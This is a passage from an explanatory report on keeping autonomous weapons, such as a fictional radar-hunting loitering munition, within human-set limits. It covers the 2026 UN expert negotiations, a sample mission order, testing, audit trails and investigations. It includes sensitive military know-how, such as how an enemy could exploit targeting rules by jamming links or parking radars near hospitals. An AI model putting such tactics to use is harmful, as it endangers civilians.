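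The camera can't see people indoors, and it may miss them under trees or when the ground is nearly as warm as they are. Suppose there is a 10 per cent chance that civilians are near the radar, and the camera detects them 80 per cent of the time when they are. Even if it never raises a false alarm, an empty picture lowers that chance only to about 2 per cent (0.02 ÷ 0.92).

A radar usually has a crew, so a munition that breaks off whenever it detects a person will rarely attack a radar. Planners could let it attack if it detects no more people than a normal crew, perhaps six, but a thermal camera that counts six people can't tell whether they are a crew or a family. An enemy could also make the munition break off by parking its radars next to a market, although that would be unlawful.

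### Changes during the mission

These limits lose their value if the weapon can change them. Engineers can lock the mission file at launch, accept only updates that carry an authorised person's digital signature, and stop a neural network from learning in flight. The lock fails if it leaves out an important setting. A munition might keep to its area and target list but lower the confidence it requires before attacking, because nobody had classed that threshold as a mission parameter. An authorised person could also sign and send the wrong file.

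The rule on this in the December 2025 draft by the GGE on LAWS covered only significant changes, which left room for harmless adjustments such as a new route around a storm, but the draft didn't define "significantly". Turkey later said, according to a United Nations transcript, that such a rule should still permit autonomous functions, including navigation and self-protection, within parameters that a person has already authorised. Self-protection is more worrying than navigation because if a drone may fire at anything that tracks it, it has in effect acquired a new kind of target, which could include civilian radars.

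### Switching the weapon off

Being able to deactivate a weapon gives people some protection against dangers the other limits missed. The operator can send a stop command if there is a radio link; otherwise the weapon has to destroy itself when a timer runs out or a fault occurs, or go inert when its battery dies. Jamming can block a stop command, and an enemy who breaks the encryption could send a false one. A weapon that self-destructs drops debris on whatever is below, and if the self-destruct mechanism fails, a live warhead is left on the ground.

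The CCW's 1996 rules on mines limit how often self-destruct mechanisms may fail. No more than 10 per cent of remotely delivered anti-personnel mines may fail to destroy themselves within 30 days. Each mine must also have a back-up that deactivates it, so that no more than 1 in 1,000 still works as a mine after 120 days. The December draft on autonomous weapons had no comparable figure. Under the draft, weapons should be capable of timely deactivation "and/or" have a self-destruct or similar mechanism, so a state could choose whichever was easier to build.

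### What the UN experts changed

The group never agreed on the December 2025 draft. UNODA (2026) lists a new version in June, a draft report in July and a revised draft dated 3 September, the day before the group adopted its report. 한겨레21's *‘인간 통제’ 문턱 낮아진 AI 무기, 재앙 되나* (2026), an article in a South Korean news weekly, compared the published report with the June version and found that many of the safeguards had been removed. The table combines the article's findings with what delegations said during the final week.

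| Subject | Draft of December 2025 | By adoption on 4 September 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Effects of an attack | No use if people cannot anticipate and limit them as IHL requires | Deleted, according to 한겨레21 |
| Type of target | A way to limit the scale of an operation; a separate clause restricted use to "military objects" | The July draft had no such restriction, and the ICRC asked states to add "by nature" |
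| Area and duration | Ways to limit the scale of an operation | Still in the text debated that week; not among the deletions that 한겨레21 lists |
| Number of engagements | A way to limit the scale of an operation | Deleted, according to 한겨레21 |
| Changes to mission parameters | No significant change by the system without human intervention | Accounts conflict |
| Deactivation | Timely deactivation, self-destruction or a similar mechanism | Not among the deletions that 한겨레21 lists |
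| The human part | "Human judgement and control" | "Control and human judgment" |

The ICRC describes the December clause on "military objects" as an earlier version of its own proposal. But that clause didn't include the words "by nature", and someone could argue that a bus full of soldiers is a military object too.

The accounts conflict over whether the group kept the rule on mission parameters. The magazine 한겨레21 lists it among the deletions, but Turkey was still interpreting a paragraph 36(d) on the subject a few hours before the group adopted the report. In a statement dated the same day, Human Rights Watch (2026) urged states to keep the assurance that only a human can change a system's target and mission parameters. Delegates may have cut the rule that evening, or kept a weaker version that the magazine did not count.

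The most important change is probably the deletion of the test for anticipating and limiting effects. According to 한겨레21, Israel argued that the law requires attackers to make reasonable efforts to assess the expected harm, using the information they have, but does not make foreseeing a weapon's effects a condition of lawful use. Austria replied that the test had long been in the text without objection and fully reflected existing law. Without it, commanders no longer have a plain statement in the report of what the rules on indiscriminate attacks mean for this kind of weapon. The report's omission of predictability is in line with national policies on military AI, which largely avoid the term, according to an abstract by the lawyer Rain Liivoja reproduced in Legal Theory Blog's *Liivoja on Predictability in the Governance of Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026).

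The dispute over word order concerned what "control" means. Pakistan had explained in 2025 that judgement means deciding, for example, whether a target is lawful and whether the expected harm is excessive, while control means being able to carry out that judgement by starting or stopping an attack or changing its target. Human Rights Watch wanted "human" attached to both terms. Israel preferred the new order because the old phrase could suggest continuous human control, according to the transcript in the United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026). The British delegate said that human mechanisms are only one part of the controls that lawful use may require. Software can apply a geofence, for example, but a person still has to judge where the boundary should go.

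Delegations also disagreed about whether states must apply all the measures. According to the United Nations transcript, the ICRC argued that all are required, although the details will vary, and pointed out that the text set no maximum area or duration. Canada did not regard the measures as existing obligations or think that states had to apply them all together. On its reading, a state could confine a weapon to a small area and leave it there for a week. Bangladesh warned that phrases such as "can limit" would make safeguards optional.

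The Chair later told a preparatory meeting that the report still specifies how people exercise control and judgment, and includes relevant measures. Austria complained, in the same transcript in the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*, that a few delegations had proposed fundamental changes at the last minute.

### Advance control directives

Commanders still need a way to turn general measures into instructions for a specific weapon on a specific day. In 2023 the researcher Kate Devitt proposed the advance control directive, modelled on the advance care directive, in which patients record, while they can still decide, which treatments they would accept later. A control directive would be a kind of contract, agreed before deployment, that authorises a system to act in a future situation. Devitt intended it for operations too fast for a person to follow,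 or so slow that nobody could stay attentive.

For the radar hunt, the commander would sign the directive, with contributions from the operator, the intelligence staff, a lawyer and engineers who know the test results. It would set out the targets, area, hours and conditions for stopping, and how the weapon should respond to events the planners could foresee. This lets people think carefully while they still have time, and gives investigators a record to compare later with what the weapon did.

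The medical comparison has weaknesses. A patient accepts a risk to their own life, whereas a commander accepts one on behalf of strangers. A doctor or relative can work out how a care directive applies to an illness the patient didn't quite foresee, but a munition can't interpret its instructions that way. An enemy, unlike a disease, can also exploit the wording of instructions. If the enemy discovers that munitions won't strike anything within 500 metres of a clinic, it has a reason to park its radars there.

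The ICRC's view that instructions issued beforehand are not enough by themselves also applies here. A directive can partly meet that objection if it expires quickly and if the weapon must not attack in any situation the directive does not address.

### An order for the radar hunt

Suppose after the briefing the commander switches to a version of the munition with a camera and a two-way radio link. It still selects a radar and attacks without waiting for approval, but an operator watches and can stop it. The order below is fictional, like the briefing.

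1. Purpose: destroy air-defence radars that threaten the raid at 12:30. If headquarters postpones or cancels the raid, this order ends and the operator stops the munition.
2. Targets: only the four radar types in the tested signal library. If several match, attack the strongest signal.
3. Area: the northern part of the original box, 6 by 5 kilometres, which ends well short of the southern road. Search no closer than one kilometre to any edge.
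4. Time: attack only between 11:45 and 12:15. At 11:45 the operator confirms that surveillance shows no civilians in the area or on the roads into it. Without that confirmation, do not begin.
5. Number: one munition, one attack. A second munition needs a new check and a new order.
6. Protected places: do not attack a radar within 500 metres of any site on the no-strike list. The operator stops the attack if a hospital appears that is not on the list.
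7. People: the operator stops the attack if the camera shows more people than a radar crew, anyone who appears to be a civilian, or anyone who appears to be wounded or surrendering.
8. Link: dive only while the operator's terminal is sending a "continue" signal, which it sends only while live video is arriving. If the signal stops, climb and wait. After three minutes, fly to the agreed empty field and self-destruct.
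9. Changes: only the commander may change this order.
10. Anything else: if this order does not cover a situation, do not attack.

Paragraph 6 would apply to a radar parked beside a hospital. If the hospital is on the list, the software compares its coordinates with the radar's estimated position, and the weapon does not dive. The 500 metres easily cover the 175-metre direction error. But if doctors set up a field hospital in a school that morning, only the operator can prevent the strike, and only if something visible from the air shows that the school is now a hospital. The order is stricter than the law here. The enemy must not use a hospital to shield its radar, and the radar remains a lawful target, although the attacker still has to weigh the harm to patients. A commander who thinks the raid depends on destroying this radar can look at the site and issue a new order, or change the aircraft's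 route.

If the enemy jams the link, the "continue" signal stops and the munition doesn't attack. Many simpler designs would check only whether the munition can still receive the operator's commands. A jammer that blocked the video but not the commands would then leave the operator unable to see the target while the munition remained free to attack, which is why paragraph 8 ties the signal to the picture. If the munition can't break off below 300 metres and dives at 75 metres a second, the operator can't stop it in the last four seconds and has to decide from what they saw before then. The enemy can also protect its radars by jamming the link, for as long as it keeps jamming.

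The hardest surprise to handle is a crew that leaves the radar running and walks into the open with raised hands. The receiver still detects a hostile radar, so nothing in paragraphs 2 to 6 prevents the attack. The operator has to notice the raised hands and stop it. If the camera has a 30-degree view and an image 1,920 pixels wide, a raised arm a kilometre away covers about two pixels. Zooming in would help, but the operator would see less of the surroundings. Once the operator stops the attack, the munition can circle until the crew has walked clear and then destroy the radar.

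People can surrender to an aircraft if someone is watching. In 1991, Iraqi soldiers on Faylaka Island surrendered to a drone from an American battleship, and the drone's operators saw them on video. The original munition had no link to an operator, so it would have killed the radar crew unless they had switched off the transmitter before the munition descended below 300 metres.

### Rules that sensors can't measure

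The software can check most of paragraphs 2 to 5 because they consist of lists, coordinates and times. Paragraph 7 depends on a person because no sensor directly measures whether someone is a civilian or is surrendering. *Menschliche Kontrolle beim Einsatz letaler autonomer Waffensysteme* (Deutscher Bundestag, 2026), a paper by the German parliament's research service, accepts that people can make some legal assessments before an attack but says autonomous weapons have limited ability to weigh complex legal considerations.

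Planners can sometimes replace a legal concept with a cruder measurement that errs towards restraint. A rule such as "no attack within 500 metres of a hospital" replaces part of the judgement about excessive harm. It may spare a radar that the commander could lawfully have attacked, but sparing it breaks no law. A cap on civilian deaths works less well, because whether six deaths are excessive depends on what the strike achieves, and that changes if headquarters postpones the raid it supports. Staff may also begin to treat every strike below the cap as approved.

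"Feasible" precautions are even harder to define in advance, because what is feasible depends on the commander's other weapons, observers and time. Surrender can't safely be reduced to a measurement, since a wounded soldier and one lying in ambush may be equally still. The ICRC's proposed ban on targeting people is the cautious solution for a weapon that nobody is watching.

### The cost of tight limits

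Armies value loitering munitions because they can search a wide area for a long time and find things that move and hide. The sample order restricts much of that ability. With the one-kilometre margin, the munition searches 12 square kilometres instead of 48, and for half an hour instead of about two hours.

Suppose a radar in the remaining area transmits briefly and at random, on average once an hour. The chance that it transmits at least once in *t* hours is 1 − *e*^(−*t*), which is 86 per cent for two hours and 39 per cent for half an hour. The commander can bring the chance back to 86 per cent by sending four munitions one after another on half-hour searches, with a fresh check of the roads before each. This uses up to four times as many munitions and needs surveillance throughout, but nobody has to rely on a two-hour-old judgement. The raid may also benefit if no munition finds a target,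 because a crew that keeps its radar off for fear of attack isn't guiding missiles.

Objections based on speed apply mainly to live supervision. At the expert group's last session, Singapore opposed wording under which people would "retain the capacity to give effect to that judgment" throughout a system's operation. According to the United Nations transcript, it gave the example of air defence, where threats arrive within seconds and a person could not intervene meaningfully. But a ship's crew can decide hours earlier which part of the sky its gun may fire into and what counts as a missile, and those limits need not slow the gun.

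In the radar hunt, a commander with plenty of munitions and a drone watching the roads loses little by following the order. But a commander with a single munition and no surveillance can't make the check in paragraph 4, and so is not allowed to attack under the order.

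## How can anyone check that the limits were kept?

The order for the radar hunt limits the munition to four radar types, twelve square kilometres and half an hour. If the munition kills three people in a repair yard that day, their families have only the army's word that it stayed within those limits. Anyone outside the army can check only if people collect evidence before the army fields the weapon, before each mission and after each attack. Gaps in that evidence are hard to fill later. For example, an investigator can't establish whether the munition was running approved software if nobody recorded which version it carried at launch.

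| Stage | Who checks | What they need |
|---|---|---|
| Before fielding | Lawyers who review new weapons, testers from outside the development programme, and an official who can refuse certification | The weapon, its target profile, its intended uses, and the raw trial results including the failures |
| Before a mission | The operator and a second person from the commander's staff | The signed order, the approved software and library versions, the mission file and the sensors' self-test |
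| After an attack | The unit first, then investigators from outside its chain of command, and sometimes courts or international bodies | Logs, video, witnesses, the wreckage and access to the site |

Australia described a series of checks like this to the UN experts in 2019. Its "system of control" runs from design and testing through training, rules of engagement and targeting procedures to an evaluation after the attack. On this view, control comes from the whole series, so a weapon that nobody can recall may still be under control if the earlier stages were strict. But describing a procedure doesn't prove that people followed it. The stages also depend on each other, so if the reviewers, trainers and commander all rely on the same flawed test report, their three checks provide little more protection than one.

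### Legal review

Article 36 of Additional Protocol I requires a state to determine whether using a new weapon would be unlawful in some or all circumstances. Each state reviews its own weapons and doesn't have to publish the result. The United States is not a party to the protocol but reviews its weapons as a matter of policy. According to a United Nations transcript, Ukraine told the UN experts in September 2026 that some states outside the protocol have effective review procedures while some parties have none.

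The lawfulness of an autonomous weapon depends much more on where and how people use it than that of a new rifle bullet, which a lawyer can judge largely from what it does to a body. A legal review that concludes only that the weapon is lawful is therefore of little help to a commander. A useful review would state conditions, for example that the munition may search for and attack radars over farmland with a particular signal library, but not near a harbour, where it might attack marine radars. Every commander's order would then have to stay within those conditions.

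Reviewers may have little time to check a weapon. Legal reviews and assurance normally take place while a state is buying it, and a SIPRI event note published by UNODA says that states are changing how they buy to adopt military AI faster.

### Which updates need a new review?

A review covers only the version the reviewers saw. When the enemy changes its radar signals, engineers update the munition's library of those signals, so the munition used in June may behave differently from the one lawyers approved in January. Without any further review, the first approval would become meaningless, but reviewing every change would keep munitions out of use for trivial reasons.

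The UN experts disagreed over which changes to a weapon should be reviewed. At the September session Britain proposed reviewing any change with a "material impact" on how a weapon identifies, selects and engages targets, or on its anticipated effects, because weapons lawyers already know that standard. Mexico said it shared Belgium's concerns about the alternative, "substantial". According to another United Nations transcript, the Chair put "material" throughout the draft the next morning and told delegates that words such as "substantially" were unhelpfully ambiguous.

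It is sensible to judge a change by its effects, because a small edit can alter targeting more than a large one. Lowering the confidence threshold from 85 to 80 per cent changes one number, but the munition may then attack many more wrong objects. Rewriting the engine controls could take thousands of lines of code without affecting target selection.

Testers can find out what an update has changed by running the old and new versions on the same stored cases. Suppose the old version classifies 9,400 of 10,000 images correctly and the new one 9,500. The update may have corrected 300 errors and introduced 200 new ones. If most of the new errors are buses labelled as troop carriers, the new version is more dangerous than the old one despite its higher score. Reviewers therefore need the list of cases where the two versions disagree as well as the overall scores. The 2023 version of Directive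 3000.09 requires regression tests, which check that a software change hasn't damaged critical safety features.

### Testing software that changes in use

Some software also changes between updates. An agentic AI system pursues a goal over many steps, choosing its own sources and tools. It may also remember what it did in earlier sessions, so test results from one week may not hold the next. *Testing and Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems In Military Command and Control* (Richard, Frase and colleagues, 2026) reviews 240 documented testing practices and identifies eight assumptions behind them, all of which agentic systems weaken. They include the assumptions that the system behaves repeatably and that test evidence stays current.

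Richard and colleagues use an assurance case, which consists of a claim, evidence, and an argument that the evidence supports the claim. For the radar munition, the claim might be that it attacks fewer than 2 per cent of the civilian transmitters it meets over farmland. The evidence would be the 400 trials against other transmitters, and the argument would be that the trial transmitters resembled those in the district. They find that the argument is the weak part in agentic systems. An army can therefore satisfy every procedural requirement with genuine test results and still have little reason to believe that the system will behave in the field as it did in the tests.

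They think testers can still support narrower claims if testing methods mature, for example that a system stays within a bounded mission, that software blocks certain actions while the system runs, or that testers have measured how much its behaviour varies from run to run. A named owner should be responsible for the remaining uncertainty, and the evidence should expire on a set date or when a specified event occurs. For the radar munition, the approval might lapse after 90 days, or sooner if the enemy fields a new radar.

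Their study concerns command-and-control software and leaves out narrow rule-based systems, so it doesn't show that testing fails for a Harpy-type munition. The study becomes relevant if an AI agent helps write the munition's orders. In June 2026 the Pentagon launched Agent Network, whose AI agents scan intelligence and operational systems and offer commanders options. If such an agent used an outdated map to propose the search area, even a perfectly tested munition could stay inside the wrong boundary. An investigator would then need the agent's sources and intermediate steps as well as the munition's log.

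States disagreed about how demanding the tests should be. Australia, Mexico and Ukraine wanted the experts' text to call for realistic simulations, and the ICRC suggested requiring tests to be representative. Britain wanted simulations only "when necessary", because other methods can sometimes establish how a weapon will perform. Utrecht University, an observer, objected to deleting "variable" before "environments", warning that a state could then test in a few settings unlike those where it would use the weapon.

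### Who does the testing?

Developers know a weapon best but also want the army to buy it, so someone who doesn't depend on the sale has to choose some of the tests. Browne and Bailey propose checks on military AI that include independent audits, version control and a plan for monitoring the system in service. They warn that a system that is ready when an army deploys it can become "un-ready" later.

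Independent testers are scarce, and the United States has cut back its own. The Pentagon's Office of the Director, Operational Test and Evaluation, which Congress created in 1983, approves plans for testing major weapons under realistic conditions and reports the results to Congress. In May 2025 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered the office to shrink from 94 staff to 46, saying that this would remove duplicated work and save more than $300 million a year.

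The Army, Navy and Air Force still have their own agencies for operational testing after the cut, but those agencies belong to the services that want the weapons. The central office was well placed to notice if a service had left out an awkward test, such as one with eight radars transmitting at once, but with half the staff it can examine fewer test plans in detail. Machine-learning software needs closer examination than most weapons because testers must also find out where the test images came from and whether the developers had already seen them.

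### The check before launch

A well-tested weapon can still go into combat without the right data. Before the first Patriot shootdown in 2003, the battery had not loaded the codes for the unencrypted identification mode, and no trial of the Patriot's software could have revealed the omission.

For the radar hunt, the operator would first compare digital fingerprints of the installed software and signal library with those of the approved versions. A fingerprint is a short number, computed by a program called a hash function, that changes completely if even one character of the file changes. Matching fingerprints would show that the approved files were installed, but not whether those files work well. A second person would then compare the loaded mission file with the commander's order, reading the coordinates and times from the munition itself because the planning screen wouldn't show an error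 that occurred during loading.

*Law at the Speed of AI* (Blycha, Myint and colleagues, 2026) proposes an architecture that would continue this check during the flight. A registry would link each AI system to a legally responsible person. A machine-readable legal document would set out what the system may do, and software would evaluate that document whenever the system acts. Blycha, Myint and colleagues include autonomous weapons among the systems this architecture could govern, and would treat a mission plan as one of these documents.

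In the radar hunt, the munition would have to confirm that the commander's authority was still valid before it dived. If headquarters had postponed the raid and withdrawn the authority, the check would fail. Ordinary access controls establish that a system has technical permission to act, but Blycha and colleagues point out that these controls don't show who is legally responsible or whether anyone validly granted the authority. An investigator would find both answers in the record.

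As with the operating limits, software can check a time or a boundary but not whether a precaution was "feasible". An operator might take a pass on a "legal" check to mean that someone had judged the attack lawful, when software had only compared some numbers. A munition without a communications link can't receive notice that the commander has withdrawn its authority, so it would have to rely on an expiry time. An enemy who could forge a withdrawal could ground every linked munition at once. Blycha and colleagues list defence use among the architecture's limits, and a threat model and empirical validation among the open questions.

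### A usable audit trail

An audit trail is a set of records that an investigator can use to reconstruct what people authorised, what the system did and what data it acted on. The version of the munition with a camera and a radio link would need an audit trail with at least the following records.

| Record | What an investigator could learn from it |
|---|---|
| The signed order, the briefing and any later changes | What the commander permitted and knew |
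| Fingerprints of the software, model, signal library and mission file | Whether the munition carried what reviewers had approved |
| Raw radar signals and camera images | What was there, whatever label the software gave it |
| The software's classifications, confidence scores and rejected candidates | What it recognised and what else it could have attacked |
| Each limit check, with the values it used | Whether the munition tested area, time and protected places, and with what position error |
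| What the operator's screen displayed | What the operator could have noticed |
| Every command, with the times of sending and receipt | Whether someone tried to stop the attack and whether the link worked |
| The impact point and a later inspection of the site | What the munition actually hit |

People often overlook what the operator's screen showed. The camera may record a sharp picture while jamming blurs the copy the operator sees. An investigator who watched only the camera's recording would blame the operator for missing something that never appeared on the screen.

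The munition's clock must also agree with the operator's terminal. If the munition's clock is three seconds ahead, a stop command that the operator sent in time may appear to have arrived after the munition could no longer break off. Sari noted in EJIL: Talk! that the sensors and programs contributing to a networked weapon may change from one attack to the next, so the log must identify each one that contributed.

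Complete records can be too long to use. Devitt suggests that an autonomous vehicle's logbook should compress uneventful hours and highlight changes and ambiguities, as the Bluebottle, an uncrewed Australian surveillance boat, does. That would help an operator, but an investigator also needs the full record, because the software that classified those hours as uneventful may also have made the mistake.

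The army also has to protect the records from alteration. One method links the entries in a chain by giving each one a fingerprint, *h*ₙ = *H*(*h*ₙ₋₁, *e*ₙ), where *H* is a hash function, *h*ₙ₋₁ is the previous fingerprint and *e*ₙ is the new entry. If someone changes the entry for 12:03, its fingerprint changes, and so does every later one. Someone who controls the whole log could recalculate the chain, so the system should regularly send the latest fingerprint to an office outside the unit. The log also needs a closing entry, because without one, a chain missing its last ten entries would look complete.

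None of this ensures that the original entries are accurate. If an enemy feeds the munition false navigation signals, the log will show that the munition stayed inside the search area even if it attacked a village outside. The investigator has to compare the logged position with the location of the crater.

### Whose error was it?

Suppose the munition destroys an old marine radar in a repair yard and kills three mechanics who were testing it. The times below are also fictional, and the mission follows the order set out earlier.

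- **11:20:** the installed software and signal library match the approved fingerprints.
- **11:45:** the operator confirms that surveillance shows no civilians in the area.
- **12:03:20:** the receiver detects a transmitter and matches it to a hostile radar type with 91 per cent confidence, above the threshold of 85.
- **12:03:22:** the checks on area, time, protected places and number of attacks all pass.
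- **12:03:25:** live video of the yard appears on the operator's screen.
- **12:03:41:** the dive begins, with the "continue" signal present.
- **12:03:49:** the munition passes 300 metres, below which it can't break off.
- **12:03:53:** the last image arrives.

The munition obeyed every limit that its software could check, but it hit the wrong object. The investigator first replays the saved signal to the same version of the software. If the software matches the marine radar to a hostile type every time, the recognition software or its library is at fault. If it never does, something was different in flight, perhaps a damaged receiver. If the software is learned, the investigator also tests it on slightly altered copies of the image, because a mistake that disappears when a shadow moves is harder for testers to find than one that affects every marine radar.

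The operator had 24 seconds between the first video and the last moment when the attack could be stopped. The investigator knows that the mechanics died, which makes the warning signs look more obvious than they were. To judge whether 24 seconds was enough, the investigator could show the screen recording to ten other operators, mixed in with recordings of ordinary attacks, without telling them what happened. If eight of them stop the attack, the operator probably made an error. If only one does, the army gave the operator a task that hardly anyone could do, and replacing the operator won't prevent the next accident.

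| Finding | Where it points |
|---|---|
| The approved software always matches this marine radar to a hostile type | A recognition error, which every copy of the munition shares |
| The installed library was an old one, and someone had overridden the warning | The person who prepared the munition |
| The screen clearly showed three mechanics, and the operator did nothing | The operator |
| The operator sent a stop command at 12:03:44, and the munition ignored it | The link or the stop function |
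| The testers knew that marine radars could match but left this out of the briefing | The people who prepared the briefing |
| The commander knew about the yard and its radars and left both inside the search area | The order |

An order can be unlawful even when the log shows that the munition kept every limit. If the commander expected mechanics to be in the yard and the strike to cause excessive harm, it is no defence that the munition stayed within its limits. The record of the briefing is then the most important evidence, because commanders are legally judged by what they knew or should have known at the time. The operator can't use the order as a defence either if it was manifestly unlawful, because soldiers must refuse such orders.

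Several of these findings can be true at once. The software may have misidentified the radar, the operator may have been watching another screen, and the commander may have approved the flight without asking about marine radars. Investigators who stop at the first error will correct only one of the three. They also have to interview the people involved, because records don't show why people acted as they did. Similarly, Devitt writes that a directive agreed in advance may not explain behaviour that nobody anticipated.

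### When the record explodes with the munition

The original munition had no radio link and kept no record that survived the strike. After the same attack, an investigator would have only the order, the test results, the launch settings and the crater. If other sensors recorded the marine radar's signal, engineers could replay it to find out whether the software could have made this mistake. They couldn't establish that it did, because the munition might instead have drifted, had a damaged receiver or been aiming at a nearby hostile radar that switched off during the dive.

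Sending the data before impact would help, and the log entries wouldn't need much capacity. Suppose the munition has a slow one-way transmitter that sends 10,000 bits a second. Fifty log entries of 200 bytes each (80,000 bits) would take eight seconds to send, a 50-kilobyte photograph would take 40 seconds, and a minute of ordinary video would take more than three hours. The army could therefore recover the classifications, positions and limit checks, but few of the images needed to judge whether they were right. Transmitting can also reveal the munition's position, and jamming could block the message.

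Flight recorders on airliners survive violent crashes and an hour of intense fire, but they weigh several kilograms and don't have to withstand a warhead exploding beside them. The munition could eject a small memory card before impact, but the enemy might find it first. A second drone could film the strike from a distance, which would also help with damage assessment, but the footage would not show why the munition hit that target.

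Where none of these is practical, the army should at least count a munition that disappears without a record as an unknown result, not a success. If 60 of 100 munitions leave no record and one of the other 40 hits a wrong target, the army should report one known error in 40 and 60 unknown results, rather than an error rate of 1 per cent.

### What happened to traceability in Geneva

The UN experts' July 2026 draft would have encouraged records like these. According to the ICRC, paragraph 39(c) of the draft required the operation of lethal autonomous weapons systems to be predictable, reliable, traceable and explainable. Human Rights Watch says all four requirements were removed from the adopted report.

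The terms were still in the text two days before the end. In the debate on 2 September, Spain, Mexico, Panama and Peru wanted to keep them. France, Australia and Singapore asked for a qualifier such as "adequately", since no system is perfectly predictable. On 3 September the Chair acknowledged that some delegations didn't regard these as agreed terms in IHL, but kept them and added clarifications. They were removed in the final round of changes. After ten years of discussions, states had also rejected widespread demands to include explainability, reliability and traceability in an earlier report, according to Stop Killer Robots' *Convention on Conventional Weapons runs out of road*.

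Part of the trouble was that delegations meant different things by "traceable". Britain explained that the term generally means being able to reconstruct an AI system's life cycle, the origin of its data and the logic behind its outputs, not tracing a weapon back to an accountable person. Because this is close to explainability, Britain preferred to mention only explainability. But a system can have one without the other. Even if nobody could explain a neural network, a complete log would show which version flew and whether the operator tried to stop it, facts that even a persuasive explanation of the network would not provide.

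To get around the dispute, Utrecht University, speaking also for the Asia-Pacific Institute for Law and Security, argued that the experts could omit the terms predictability, reliability and explainability because other paragraphs already covered their substance. Traceability was covered least, so the university suggested adding that states should keep operational logs or similar records detailed enough for them to reconstruct and examine how a weapon had behaved.

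This was the most practical proposal on records in that debate, but the Chair's draft the next morning went in the opposite direction. It cut the paragraph on internal investigations to what he called its essence, "without dictating or interfering in internal matters". Utrecht had identified the rule against weapons whose effects people can't anticipate as the fallback for predictability, but the experts then reportedly deleted that rule too.

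Another United Nations transcript shows that legal reviews were still in the text a few hours before adoption, when Turkey stated for the record that each state would conduct them according to its own obligations. However, the final report drops references to design and development, as Human Rights Watch notes. This weakens auditing in particular, because engineers have to design a recorder into a munition and can rarely add one after an accident.

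States still have a duty to suppress violations of IHL, and Ukraine told the experts that customary law also requires effective mechanisms for investigating them. A state would probably struggle to investigate an autonomous attack properly without records, so a lawyer could argue that existing law already implicitly requires some logging. But that argument wouldn't establish which data to keep, in what form or for how long.

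### Secrets and suppliers

Armed forces have good reasons to keep these records secret. An enemy who learned from a log that the munition ignores radars below a certain signal strength would know how to hide one. This is an argument against publishing raw logs, but not against keeping them or showing them to investigators with security clearance. An inspector from outside the unit, a military court or a parliamentary committee could examine them in private. The army could publish error rates after replacing the software.

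Companies have secrets too. Browne and Bailey advise armed forces to secure rights to data and performance in their contracts, so that they don't end up with an opaque model they can't inspect or update. A buyer who can't get the source code should at least insist on notice of every change, the right to test an update before installing it, and logs that its own investigators can read without the manufacturer's help. Otherwise, only the manufacturer will be able to interpret the evidence when its software may have caused deaths.

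Turkey has stated that nothing in the UN report requires states to share source code or training data. On that reading, whether a buyer gets them depends on its bargaining power, and a small state that buys 50 munitions may not have much. Several buyers could share a test range and a library of difficult cases, and all refuse the seller's software until it passed every case.

### Deaths that nobody records

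Investigators open an audit trail only if they learn that something went wrong. Suppose an army makes 1,000 attacks and 40 hit the wrong people, but it hears about only four. If it doesn't look for the rest, it will believe that its error rate is 0.4 per cent when it is 4 per cent, and the engineers will see no reason to examine the logs from the other 36.

In *Autonomous military targeting*, Overton (2026) criticises Britain's Ministry of Defence for failing to record civilian harm while it plans to use autonomous targeting. The ministry has acknowledged one civilian death from its air campaign against Islamic State in Iraq and Syria, in a strike in March 2018, and estimates that the campaign killed or injured more than 4,000 fighters. It may have missed other civilian deaths, because much of the bombing was in and around cities and aircraft crews can't see who is inside a building they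 destroy. A ratio that low is still possible in principle, since British crews used guided weapons and often waited for people to leave. However, a 2023 investigation by The Guardian and the monitoring group Airwars linked probable British strikes in Mosul to further civilian deaths.

Those strikes are evidence about the records against which Britain would have to judge autonomous weapons. They had human crews, so they aren't evidence about the weapons' error rate. If the ministry's figure for civilian deaths caused by its crews is far too low, an autonomous weapon with accurate records would look much worse than the crews it replaced, even if it killed fewer civilians. Autonomous weapons would look almost harmless if the ministry counted the deaths they caused in the same way.

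A better system would accept reports from residents, hospitals and aid groups and match each one to the strikes made at that place and time. The army must therefore keep the time and coordinates of every attack, including those it considers successful. It must also decide how much proof it needs to record a death. If it requires certain proof from its own aircraft, it will miss most deaths indoors. Recording separate totals for confirmed, probable and possible deaths would avoid choosing a single standard.

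### Could one state verify another's limits?

Limits on autonomy are harder to check than the number of missile silos, which arms-control inspectors can count in satellite images. A limit on autonomy may be set in software, so two drones that look identical can follow different rules. The Altius, for example, can fly with or without an operator who approves each strike. Another state therefore has to infer the limits from what the weapon carries and does.

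| Limit | What another state might observe | Why it isn't proof |
|---|---|---|
| Number of attacks | How many missiles the drone carries | The drone can land, reload and fly again |
| Duration | The size of the battery or fuel tank | This gives the longest possible flight, not the time the commander allowed |
| Area | Where strikes fall over many missions | The weapon may have found nothing to attack outside the area |
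| Type of target | What it has struck, and the code in captured wreckage | The next version may have a different target profile |
| Human approval | Whether it attacks while its link is jammed | The operator may have chosen the target before the jamming began |

Wreckage is probably the best evidence available to an enemy. Investigators in Zaporizhzhia based their account of Russian drones on missing antennas, a small computer and its unencrypted code. They could not have read the code if it had been encrypted, and they would have had less wreckage to examine if the drones had destroyed themselves more completely.

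States could give each other stronger evidence without revealing their secrets in advance. Before a mission, an army could lodge a digital fingerprint of the order and the software with a neutral body. If someone later questioned an attack, the army could show inspectors the original files, and a matching fingerprint would prove that nobody had changed them since. The army would need to add a long random number to each file before taking the fingerprint, because an enemy might otherwise guess likely coordinates and test them against it. Mark Gubrud and Jürgen Altmann proposed a similar scheme in 2013 for the International Committee for Robot Arms Control.

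The fingerprint proves that a file existed but not that the munition was running it. An army could lodge a cautious order and load a more permissive one. To catch this, inspectors would need trusted hardware inside the munition that signs a record of the software the munition starts. Neither side would readily let the other choose that hardware. An army could also refuse to open the files for the attack that mattered most. The scheme works only if states agree beforehand that refusing counts against them.

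States have not agreed to an inspection scheme. *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026) reports that the November conference decided to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument" whose legal status remains open. Because consensus is required, any one state could block an inspection scheme. Britain's suggestion that states voluntarily share how they conduct legal reviews is more achievable. It would let others judge how thorough a state's procedures are, but not whether a particular commander followed them.

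Exporting states are better placed than enemies or diplomats to check that the limits were kept. The seller's engineers know what the software should do, and the buyer will want spare parts, updates and more munitions. A seller could therefore require the buyer to return logs from one delivery before sending the next. But the seller may not want to check, because logs that revealed an unlawful attack might oblige it to stop selling.

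## Who sets the limits today, and how binding are they?

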